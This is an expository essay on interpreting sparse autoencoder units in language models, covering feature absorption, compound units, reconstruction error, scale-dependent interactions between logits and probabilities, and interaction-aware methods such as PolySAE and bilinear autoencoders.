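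The difference in total activation explains why. The network stored the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular one, so a blue square might be at (1, 1). Separate "blue" and "square" units would each need an activation of 1 to represent it, for a total of 2, while a single "blue square" unit pointing along the diagonal would need only 1.41.

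Anders and colleagues concede that when every input is a pair, the pairs may be the more natural units. They therefore let 75% of the inputs contain just one feature. More SAEs then found the true features, but some still failed. The penalty doesn't obviously explain these failures. A lone feature at (1, 0) has a penalty of 1 with its own unit and 1.41 with two diagonal units. If all features have strength 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, the average penalty when a quarter of the inputs are pairs is 1.25 with separate units and 1.41 with diagonal units. Diagonal units have the lower penalty only if pairs make up more than about 41% of the inputs, so some of these SAEs may not have reached the best solution.

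The example is also unusually favourable to compounds, because it has as many pairs as features. With ten colours and ten shapes there would be 100 pairs but only 20 features, and each pair would be rare. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the true features in such cases, but did not test this.

### General units that fall silent

In the text that language models process, one property often implies another. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that SAEs represent such pairs badly. The specific property's unit includes the general property's direction, and the general unit does not activate when the specific property is present. They call this absorption.

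Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The activation vector for "short" is f₁ + f₂. Two clean units would both take the value 1, for a total of 2. Now give the "short" unit the decoder direction f₂ + f₁ and switch the S unit off for this word. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the total is 1. Chanin and colleagues let a number δ between 0 and 1 measure how much of f₁ the specific unit has absorbed. The average total is then

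(2 − δ) × P(both properties) + P(only the general one)

which is lowest at full absorption, δ = 1. The proof allows the absorbing unit a longer decoder direction. Many SAEs fix that length at 1, in which case the unit needs an activation value of 1.41 instead of 1, but this is still less than 2.

The same result appeared in small SAEs trained on artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature and left the two unrelated ones intact. Even when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general unit's activation fell from 1 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

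To look for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of a word, removed SAE units at the word's token, and measured the effect on the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the others. In one SAE at layer 3, unit 6510 looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". A unit for the word "short" was active instead, and removing it had by far the largest effect on the answer. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction, about a fifth of unit 6510's. But it was about five times as active as unit 6510 would have been, so it contributed about as much in the S direction.

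When the researchers then subtracted the S direction from the "short" unit's contribution and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. So the model used the general property on "short" just as it does on other words, and the exception existed only in the SAE's units.

Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds released by other groups, and was more common in wide SAEs and in those with few active units. The counts are probably too low, because a case counts only if the general units are completely inactive and one other unit has a much larger effect than the rest. The measure therefore misses partial absorption and absorption by several units together. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the letter information to a different token.

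### What the exceptions buy

Absorption gives the general unit the same kind of condition as p in the toy network: "starts with S, unless the word is short". It can also make the unit's effect look steadier, because the effect cloud contains only inputs on which the unit is active and so may leave out those where its effect would be unusual. A test like FEGA could then give the unit a better score because it is inactive on those inputs.

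The SAE's irregular conditions don't guarantee steadier effects, though. The usual training loss doesn't depend on the later layers, so it produces the same exceptions whether or not the two properties interact there. If b never occurs without a, natural inputs contain only three states: neither, a alone, and both. A constant and two coefficients can fit any three outputs exactly, so there is no interaction to remove on these inputs. For example, y = 2a + 4b fits outputs of 0, 2 and 6. An experimenter could still find an interaction by removing a and leaving b, which creates a state that never occurs naturally.

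Absorption therefore causes a problem that the toy network's p and r don't necessarily cause. The label "short" is also incomplete, because removing its unit removes the spelling information too. Someone who wanted to suppress the first-letter property would have to find every specific unit that absorbed it.

### Taking compound units apart

If larger SAEs contain many compounds, it should be possible to split their decoder directions into simpler ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, did this by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE, trained on GPT-2 Small, had 49,152 units. The meta-SAE had 2,304 and used about four of them for each direction. For a unit active on "Einstein", the parts included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words that start with a capital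 E.

GPT-4o mini described the parts and then guessed which of five units a set of parts belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for chance. The parts also resembled the units of smaller SAEs, about the size of the meta-SAE, so a larger SAE seems to combine properties that a smaller one represents separately. This fits the example of colours and shapes, in which one "blue square" unit replaces a unit for blue and a unit for square.

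But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could be information specific to Einstein, or parts that 2,304 meta-units were too few to capture. Some of the units added in larger SAEs also represent information that smaller SAEs miss. When Leask and colleagues doubled an SAE from 768 to 1,536 units, 657 of the larger SAE's units had no close counterpart in the smaller one. Adding such units to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction.

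Where an interaction goes depends on the compound's direction. Suppose that the direction of "blue square" is exactly d_blue + d_square. The later layers then receive the same vector as they would from two separate units. They may still combine blue and square non-additively, but the interaction is now part of the single unit's effect. Removing the unit from the toy network's state with both properties lowers y by 6, and we can't tell from the total that 3 of the 6 came from the combination. If the compound's direction also has a part that neither "blue" nor "square" explains, an earlier layer may have computed the combination.

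### What the reconstruction leaves out

An interaction can also disappear from the units because the SAE doesn't reconstruct the part of the vector that carries it. Imagine that an earlier layer has computed ab and stored it along a direction of its own, and that the later layers compute y = 2a + b + 3e, where e is the amount of that direction. The SAE has units for a and b but none for e. Experimenters who follow the procedure of Ma and colleagues switch a and b on and off while leaving the rest of the vector alone. On a text with both properties, e stays at 1 throughout, and they measure

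y = 3 + 2a + b

The two effects add exactly and are the same on every input. But the units account for only half of the output of 6, and the rest comes from the reconstruction error, which the experiment holds constant.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what this error contains in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They used linear regression to predict the error vector from the original activation vector. The prediction is the linear part of the error, and the remainder is the nonlinear part. Depending on the SAE, the linear part explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error.

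In the example above, the missing e would be in the linear part, since projecting the activation vector onto e's direction recovers it. Engels and colleagues suggest that features an SAE has not yet learned are mostly in the linear part. A larger SAE may learn them, and the linear part did shrink as the SAEs grew. The nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers when the number of active units was fixed, and fell somewhat at other layers. A better method for choosing activation values reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

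"Nonlinear" here describes how the error depends on the activation vector, not how later layers respond to it. The encoder can produce a nonlinear error even when the network stores two properties, a and b, separately. Suppose a unit correctly takes the value 1 when a occurs alone, but only 0.8 when b occurs too. The reconstruction is short by 0.2 of a's direction exactly when both occur, so the error is proportional to the product ab. If later layers multiply a by 5, a contributes 5 in both cases. The unit accounts for all 5 when b is absent but only 4 when b is present. Its effect per unit of activation is 5 either way, because the encoder has left the remaining 1 in the error.

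Both parts of the error affect the model's performance. When Engels and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 9B's activation vector with the reconstruction plus one part of the error, each part restored the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size. They also trained an SAE on each part. Both SAEs left much of the variance unexplained, with only a small difference between the nonlinear part (59%) and the linear part (54%). The units learned from the nonlinear part were somewhat harder to interpret.

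None of these experiments measured interactions, so they show only that the error could contain them. But a dictionary with a larger error should not be credited with fewer interactions until someone checks whether the error contains them. For instance, a strong penalty on the crosscoder reduced the overlap between its units but also halved its performance in one layer. Attribution graphs can miss interactions in a similar way, because they put whatever passes through attention into frozen constants.

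A direct check would be to treat the reconstruction error as one more unit. Ma and colleagues' experiment would then have 17 things to keep or remove instead of 16. If the error interacts strongly with the units, it is part of the computation the units were supposed to explain. Removing all of the error is a large change, so it would make sense to repeat the test removing only half.

### Interactions that depend on the scale

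Sometimes changing the output's scale is enough to remove interactions from a description, without changing the units or the network. These four outputs and their natural logarithms are an example.

| a | b | Output | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.79 |

On the original scale, a doubles the output and b triples it, so their interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the interaction is 0 on the log scale.

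Experimental psychologists met this problem long before SAEs existed. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considers an experiment in which people's probability of answering correctly falls more between two tests in one condition than in another. This doesn't by itself show that information in memory decays faster in the first condition, because the probability is only an indicator of that information, and the relation between them is usually unknown. Loftus draws four possible curves for this relation. With two of them the interaction is also present in the information, with one it vanishes, and with one it reverses.

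Some interactions survive every change of scale that preserves the order of the outputs. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call these nonremovable and the others removable. The exclusive-or of two coins, a and b, is nonremovable. Turning a on raises the output when b is off and lowers it when b is on. An order-preserving scale can stretch or shrink these changes but can't reverse them, so they can't become equal. The interaction in y = a + b − ab is also nonremovable. Here a adds 1 when b is off and nothing when b is on, and no order-preserving scale can turn an effect of zero into a positive one, or the reverse.

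The interaction in y = 2a + b + 3ab is removable. Its outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 6, and relabeling the 6 as 3 leaves 2a + b, which has no interaction. This is why the best additive model could put the four outputs in the right order despite the interaction. With two on-off units, every interaction is removable if each unit moves the output in the same direction whether the other unit is on or off.

With more than two units, a single scale has to make all their effects add. Suppose that a and b each raise the output from 0 to 1 alone and to 3 together, while c and d each raise it to 1 alone and to 1.5 together. For both pairs to be additive, the steps from 1 to 3 and from 1 to 1.5 would each have to be as large as the step from 0 to 1 on the new scale. No order-preserving scale can do this, because it has to keep 3 above 1.5. Near-additivity on the logit scale is therefore harder to achieve in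 a description with 16 units than in one with two.

A change of scale can also create interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of a 100 km drive, where the same 10 km/h increase in speed saves 30 minutes when going from 40 to 50 km/h but only 14 minutes when going from 60 to 70 km/h.

### Logits and probabilities

Psychologists rarely know how their measurements relate to what they want to study. Loftus notes that researchers who know the exact relation can transform the data and analyse the quantity of interest directly. Researchers who study neural networks can do this because they can compute the logits and the probabilities from the same run.

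Whether to measure effects on logits or probabilities depends on the question. Logits are closer to the internal computation because the unembedding forms them by addition, so they are better for studying how the last layers combine information. Probabilities are better for estimating how often a model will give a harmful answer. Two units can have additive effects on the logit of such an answer and still interact strongly in their effect on its probability. That interaction matters to someone responsible for the model's behaviour, even though it disappears when the effects are measured on logits.

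With only two possible answers, the probability of one always rises with its logit minus the other's. A language model has many possible tokens, and the probability of each depends on all their logits, so a unit's effect on a probability can change sign even if all effects on the logits add exactly. For example, suppose tokens A, B and C have logits of 0, −10 and 0, unit a raises A's logit by 1 and B's by 2, and unit b raises B's by 10. Unit a then raises the probability of A when b is inactive and lowers it when b is active.

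| | Probability of A without a | Probability of A with a |
|---|---|---|
| b off | 50% | 73% |
| b on | 33% | 24% |

When b is off, B is too unlikely to matter, and a makes A more likely. When b is on, a boosts B more than A, so A becomes less likely. No rescaling of the probability of A can remove this interaction. It disappears if we measure the logit of A instead, but the logit is not a rescaling of that probability. Whether an interaction is removable therefore depends on the readout.

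Effects do change sign in practice. Tan and colleagues' steering vectors, for example, had the opposite of the intended effect on many questions. Stretching the scale of the logit difference cannot make such a vector's effect constant. A readout based on answer letters would remove the variation that came from letter preferences, but not the rest.

### When the compound belongs to the network

Combinations may be the real properties, and the simple properties artefacts of the description. The case against compounds assumes the opposite. Networks routinely compute combinations, and later layers can use the result as a separate piece of information. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has a unit for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. The last digit of the sum depends on both digits together, so a unit for the pair is more useful for finding it than a unit for each digit. A description that includes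 the pair unit hides nothing about later layers, because the interaction took place earlier, when the network computed the pair from the digits.

We can distinguish the two possibilities with interventions. Two networks can give the same output y on every input but compute it differently. In one, the activation vector at some layer contains only a and b, and the later layers compute y = 2a + b + 3ab. In the other, the vector at that layer also contains c = ab, computed by an earlier layer, and the later layers compute y = 2a + b + 3c. The table shows how much y changes when we intervene at that layer.

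| Experiment | Later layers combine a and b | Vector already contains c |
|---|---|---|
| Add a and b to an input with neither | +6 | +3 |
| Remove a from an input with both | −5 | −2 |
| Remove c's own direction from an input with both | 0 | −3 |

In the second network, adding a and b by hand doesn't produce c, because the layer that computes c has already run. The compound has its own direction and effect, so a good dictionary should include it. In the first network, a compound unit only merges two contributions that the later layers still process separately.

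Chanin and colleagues ran a test of this type on the word "short". After they subtracted the general S direction, the "short" unit no longer affected the spelling, so the compound had no separate effect on this readout. The unit may still carry its own information about the meaning of "short". They published this test for only one word, and their counts of absorption across SAEs rely on ablations without the subtraction.

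For a wider test, one could replace each compound unit's contribution with the parts the meta-SAEs provide, switch those parts on and off separately in the original network, and compare their SAR₁ with that of the whole units. If "scientist" and "German" interact strongly while the effects of "Einstein" and its neighbours add, the larger dictionary has moved the interactions inside its units. In a related experiment on the original network, Ma and colleagues applied random rotations and found that mixing the units increases interactions. But a random mixture isn't a simpler property, so this doesn't show whether the SAE's own units are compounds.

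### Combinations the dictionary has never seen

A list of combinations gives no information about a combination that isn't on it. If a and b never occurred together in the SAE's training texts, nothing in training pushes it to learn r. On the first text that contains both, it would probably activate p and q, whose effects of 2 and 1 add up to 3, while the network's actual output is 6. If the network computed 2a + b instead, 3 would be correct. Testing new combinations can therefore show whether additivity comes from the network or from listing cases.

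Lachapelle and colleagues' additive decoder passed a test like this when it generated images of two balls in combinations of positions absent from its training images. But they had trained the decoder to be additive, so the result concerns removing interactions from a network rather than describing one that is already trained.

For language models, Mueller and colleagues came close to this test. They trained SAEs on sentences in which positive sentiment and science were correlated, then tested them on sentences where the two varied independently. But even at a correlation of 0.9, the training data still included some sentences with only one of the two properties, and the steering tests measured side effects, not whether the units could be used to predict the output for a new combination. Their grammar would make it easy to run a stricter version that leaves out all positive sentences about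 science when training the SAE, then compares the units' predicted and actual effects on those sentences.

### How many units additivity needs

If additivity comes from giving combinations of properties their own units, it should improve mainly as the dictionary grows, and the number of units should grow much faster than the number of properties they describe. With n colours and n shapes, a dictionary of single properties needs 2n units, while a dictionary of colour-shape pairs needs n². We can count this way only when we know the properties, as we do in Mueller and colleagues' grammar.

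In ordinary text, the width of the SAE has to serve as a substitute. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs of GPT-2 Small, from 768 to 98,304 units. The average number of active units rose only from 35 to 44, while the reconstruction error fell by 58%. Larger dictionaries therefore describe each vector more accurately with about as many units, which could be expected whether the added units represent compounds or new information. Measuring SAR₁ on the same SAEs would help distinguish these explanations. If the residual fell only when a meta-SAE could split the extra units, compounds would be the likely reason. The comparison should hold the number of tested units fixed, since the residual rises with it, and should also report the reconstruction error.

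### Agreement across readouts

Checking for an effect of the scale is the easiest of these tests because it needs no new runs. The runs that give one logit also give all the others, and researchers can use these to calculate the probabilities and log-probabilities and measure the interactions on each scale. An interaction that is present for the probability but absent for the logits comes from the final conversion of logits into probabilities. An interaction that changes the sign of a unit's effect on every reasonable readout is much harder to attribute to the choice of scale.

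Ma and colleagues measured the effects of removals in logits and the effects of steering in accuracy, so their two experiments don't provide this comparison. Mueller and colleagues found near-perfect additivity in the log-odds of a linear probe. The same steering runs could show whether the effects on the model's own next-token predictions are also nearly additive.

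## Can interactions be described instead of removed?

The rule "a adds 2, and 3 more if b is on" describes the toy network exactly, without retraining it or adding a compound unit. Several recent methods also include interactions in the description.

### A decoder with products

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual SAE encoder, so a unit still responds to a direction in the activation vector. They change the decoder, which now also has terms for pairs and triples of units:

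x̂ = d₀ + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼpᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖtᵢⱼₖ

The vector pᵢⱼ is what units i and j jointly add to their separate contributions when both have an activation of 1. If every p and t is zero, the result is a standard SAE.

Their SAE for GPT-2 Small has 16,384 units, which form about 134 million pairs. A separate vector of 768 numbers for each pair would take about 100 billion parameters. Koromilas and colleagues instead pass all the pairs through 64 shared modes. Each unit has a weight uᵢᵣ in mode r. The mode adds up the weighted activation values, squares the sum, and adds a fixed vector cᵣ in that proportion:

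pair terms = Σᵣ (Σᵢ uᵢᵣzᵢ)² cᵣ

The triple terms use cubes in the same way. This restriction, called low rank, keeps the number of added parameters small. The SAE has only about 3% more parameters than a standard one, and most of the extra ones come from a new way of writing the linear part.

Their best-known example is the token "Starbucks" after a sentence about espresso, where a "star" unit and a "coffee" unit are both active. Suppose the units' activations are 2 and 3, and each has a weight of 0.5 in a mode with output vector c.

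| Active units | Linear part | Weighted sum | Added by the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| star | 2d_star | 1 | 1c |
| coffee | 3d_coffee | 1.5 | 2.25c |
| both | 2d_star + 3d_coffee | 2.5 | 6.25c |

The interaction is 6.25 − 1 − 2.25 = 3 along c, which could be a direction for a brand. With the one mode in the table, the star unit adds 2d_star + 1c when coffee is inactive and 2d_star + 4c when coffee is active, although the star unit's activation is 2 in both cases. A second mode, with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and output vector −c, would cancel what each unit adds along c by itself, so c would appear only when both are active.

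PolySAE gives up the constant contribution of a standard SAE unit to represent "Starbucks" through its parts. A standard SAE would need a compound unit for the brand, or would have to describe it as star plus coffee, like any other token that involves both. Still, the standard SAE in the comparison described this token reasonably. Its unit for words like "Apple" and "Google" was active there, which places Starbucks among well-known companies.

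### Better classification, similar reconstruction

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with standard SAEs on four language models and three types of SAE, for a total of 12 comparisons. They tested how well a single unit could classify texts by properties such as language, topic and sentiment, choosing the unit whose average activation differed most between the classes. The average F1 score, which reflects both false alarms and missed cases, was 66.4 for standard SAEs and 74.7 for PolySAE.

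The gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 Small and 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model. It also shrinks when the classifier can use more units. Adding the paper's reported improvements from using five units to its one-unit scores gives PolySAE an average lead of 5.5 points, but for one type of SAE on Gemma, the standard version is 7 points ahead. Part of PolySAE's advantage therefore comes from putting into one unit information that a standard SAE spreads over several.

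PolySAE's reconstruction error was about the same as that of standard SAEs, slightly higher in seven comparisons and lower in three. This is surprising if standard SAEs miss a large non-additive part of the activation vector, because a decoder that can represent that part should have a lower error. The products may have helped the units specialise without recovering much new information. But the published ablations can't confirm this, because all three decoder versions they compare include products, so the effect of the products can't be separated from that of rewriting the linear part.

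### Does a low correlation show composition?

The paper's main evidence that the interaction terms are meaningful comes from the weights. Koromilas and colleagues calculated each pair's interaction strength, which is essentially the length of pᵢⱼ, and counted how often both units were active on the same token across a million texts. Interaction strength and this count had a correlation of only 0.06. In a standard SAE, the covariance of two units' activations correlated with the same kind of count at 0.82. They conclude that PolySAE's interaction terms capture composition and not just co-occurrence.

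These correlations aren't comparable. Covariance is calculated from how the units are active together, so it's bound to follow co-occurrence, and probably would for PolySAE's units too. Interaction strength depends only on the weights. Random weights would also give a correlation near zero, so a value of 0.06 can't distinguish composition from noise. Shuffling the weights, or checking whether a second training run finds the same strong pairs, would provide a control.

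Real composition can be related to frequency. "New" and "York", for example, often occur together, and the combination has its own meaning.

The shared modes also assign a strength to every pair, including pairs that were never active together in training. The strengths for those pairs come from what the modes learned from other pairs. If these strengths turn out to be right, that would be much better evidence of composition. To test this, researchers could exclude every token on which "star" and "coffee" are both active from the training data, then check whether the pair term reduces the reconstruction error on those tokens.

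Koromilas and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini judge 70,000 of the stronger pairs. They gave it typical tokens for both units and sentences in which both were active, and it rated how well the sentences matched the combined concept. About 12% of the pairs scored above 0.9. But a sentence that activates both units will often fit both labels, whatever their interaction weight. Rating weakly interacting pairs whose units co-occur as often as those in the stronger pairs would show how much of the 12% is due to co-occurrence alone.

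### Interactions in the vector and in the output

A pair term describes the activation vector at one layer, so even a well-supported one needn't correspond to an interaction in the output. For example, the two networks discussed earlier both compute y = 2a + b + 3ab. In the first, an earlier layer has already stored the product ab along its own direction. PolySAE can represent that direction as the pair term of a and b, and removing a together with the pair term correctly lowers y by 5. In the second, the vector contains only a and b, and later layers combine them. The best pair term is then zero, and PolySAE reduces to a standard SAE, although the interaction in the output is still 3. PolySAE can also learn a pair term that later layers don't use.

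The paper's steering experiment could have connected the two. Koromilas and colleagues tested 27 combinations, such as Canada and oil, on 12 neutral prompts each. They added a multiple of dᵢ + dⱼ to the activation vector in GPT-2 Small and measured the rank of a target token among the model's predictions. PolySAE's directions improved the rank in 71% of the 324 cases compared with no steering. For 21 of the 27 combinations, they did better on average than a standard SAE's directions. On a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline, steering with PolySAE's directions produced "Keystone XL", while steering with the standard SAE's produced "Trans Mountain pipeline".

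But dᵢ + dⱼ is only the linear part. The steering vector left out the pair term pᵢⱼ, so the experiment can't show that pᵢⱼ affects the output. The results suggest that PolySAE's individual directions are good for steering, at least for combinations chosen from its own examples. A direct test would add pᵢⱼ to dᵢ + dⱼ and compare the change in the target's logit with the change from adding a random vector of the same length.

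Ma and colleagues' pairwise models predicted the output better than additive ones, but they fitted the pair terms to that output, separately for each prompt. PolySAE's pair terms are the same for every input, and nobody has yet checked whether they predict the same interactions.

### Reading interactions from the network's weights

With a suitable architecture, one can calculate the interactions in a layer without fitting anything to its outputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, study gated MLPs without the curve on the gate, so each neuron simply multiplies its two weighted sums. If the units before and after the layer come from SAEs, the input to a later unit k is

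Σ qₖᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ, summed over pairs of earlier units

The coefficients qₖᵢⱼ are determined by the weights, so they are the same on every input. Each coefficient connects two earlier units to a later one, so an explanation can state exactly how one earlier unit changes the effect of the other. A transcoder's connections are also fixed, but each links only one earlier unit to one later unit. The later unit still has a threshold, however, and the formula covers only what the SAEs reconstruct.

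Their main example for language is negation, where a modifier has to change the effect of sentiment. In a six-layer model trained on simple stories, they found a unit that promotes words like "good" and "safe" after a negation. Its largest coefficients connect units for negation words with units that promote negative words such as "bad", and neither kind has much effect on the first unit without the other.

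The researchers also broke the unit's coefficients down into patterns that don't interact with each other. Like the earlier rotation of z₁z₂, this turns the product of negation and negative sentiment into two squares of equal size and opposite sign. The real unit had two dominant patterns, with strengths of 0.62 and −0.66, about as expected. Together, the two patterns had a correlation of 0.66 with the unit's activation. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this case. The patterns are also specific to one output, and another unit's coefficients may call for a different pair.

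The method also needs a bilinear model, and most current models are not bilinear. Bilinear models performed as well as standard gated ones when trained for the same time, and slightly worse when trained on the same amount of data. Attention and normalisation would still create interactions that these coefficients don't include.

### Quadratic units for ordinary models

Bilinear autoencoders apply similar mathematics to the activation vectors of ordinary models. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025), a unit's activation is the product of two weighted sums of the vector's coordinates. The autoencoder reconstructs all the products of pairs of coordinates, not the coordinates. For the vector (2, 3), the targets are 4, 6, 6 and 9. Since (−2, −3) has the same products, the method can't distinguish a vector from its opposite.

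The interactions in this method are therefore between coordinates of the activation vector, whereas PolySAE's are between units. The benefit is that any weighted sum of such units is also a quadratic formula, and its coefficients show what the combination responds to. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) combines squares into larger units such as (w₁ · x)² − (w₂ · x)². This unit is high when the vector has a large component along w₁ and a small one along w₂, meaning that the first property is present without the second. One of the paper's units for Qwen 3.5 is positive on "for example" and "for instance" and negative on "for" elsewhere.

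An exception of this kind is visible in the formula, while in a standard SAE it may only show up as a general unit that is unexpectedly inactive. But quadratic units only describe where activation vectors lie, not what later layers do with them. They also aren't unique, since autoencoders with different restrictions recovered the same subspace of the activation vectors with different units. The choice of restriction therefore partly determines which units appear to combine.

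### Separate codes for identity and integration

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that a network's activation vectors contain one code for which concepts are present and another for how they combine. For example, "surprise" might lead to joy when combined with "birthday" but to anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". He trained an SAE on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, along with a second component that uses the SAE's activation values to correct its reconstruction. The correction has a linear part and a part made from products of pairs.

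The combined model's reconstruction error was 41% lower than that of an SAE alone. Claflin also replaced the language model's activation vectors with the reconstructions and measured how far its predictions shifted. The linear correction reduced this shift by 50.9%, the products by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%. The products therefore added only one percentage point to the linear correction's reduction. The linear correction is a weighted sum with fixed weights, which can't represent an interaction. Claflin acknowledges that it may capture combinations that a much larger SAE could also learn.

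Claflin looked for interactions in the output using an earlier version of the model, in which he trained the SAE before the correction. A second SAE split that version's product component into "integration" units, and he clamped one of them to several strengths. He measured the logits of four lists of words, one for each combination of formal or casual and emotional or neutral. The effect on casual emotional words differed from what the separate effects of formality and emotion would predict (p = 0.027). Clamping the linear part did not produce this pattern.

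The test doesn't show that two units interact, because only one unit was clamped, and formality and emotion are properties of the output words. Adding a single fixed direction to the activation vector can also raise the logits of casual emotional words more than those of the other three lists. Showing an interaction would require changing a formality unit and an emotion unit separately and together, and measuring the same logit each time. The integration units were also hard to interpret, because their strongest activations were on tokens such as "that" and a closing bracket.

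### Units to read together

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom recommend the simpler step of checking which other units tend to be active with a unit before interpreting it. For pairs of SAE units in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, they divided the number of tokens on which both units were active by the number on which at least one was. Linking the pairs with the highest ratios produced small clusters and left most units unlinked.

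In one cluster from GPT-2 Small, seven units each respond to a day of the week. An eighth looks like another "Tuesday" unit when examined alone. But it also activates on tokens for other days, along with that day's unit, when the token has no space before it, so it distinguishes "Friday" from " Friday". Its activation can't be interpreted correctly without checking the other seven units.

A cluster in Gemma-2-2B contains a unit for "some of" and one for "all of". When both are active, the phrase is usually something in between, more like "many of" if the first unit is stronger and "almost all of" if the second is. A reader therefore needs both activations but no interaction term, because the mixture could be a weighted sum of two directions with additive effects on the output. Clarke and colleagues measured only when units are active, and units can always be active together without interacting.

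They found that most units in the clusters could still be understood individually, and that clusters became smaller and rarer in larger SAEs. One possible reason is that a larger SAE can replace such groups with compound units. Clusters also wouldn't predict PolySAE's interaction terms well, because the strength of those terms is almost unrelated to co-occurrence.

### The length of a pairwise explanation

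Interaction terms can make an explanation more accurate but too long to use. PolySAE has 64 active units on a token. A standard explanation has one term for each unit, but the units also form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. If each term took ten seconds to read, reading the single units would take about 11 minutes, the pairs more than five hours, and the triples nearly five days.

Most pairs may interact too weakly to matter. Among the 10,000 most active units in the GPT-2 Small SAE, about 292,000 of 50 million pairs (0.6%) had a non-negligible interaction strength. If the same share held for the pairs active on one token, only about 12 would need reading, which would be manageable unless the 2,000 weak ones together have an important effect. Researchers could check this by deleting all but the strong pair terms and measuring the reconstruction error again.

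The list could also be shortened by using the 64 modes, which produce exactly the same pair terms with far fewer entries. But each mode is a weighted sum over potentially thousands of units, and nothing in training pushes it to involve only a few, so the modes might be no easier to interpret than neurons.

Pearce and colleagues found more encouraging results in three bilinear language models. Two patterns were enough to predict most later units' activations with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where those units were active. But each pattern is a direction in the activation vector, so someone still has to work out what it represents. Pearce and colleagues caution that a pattern may not correspond to a single concept, especially when an output depends on many patterns.
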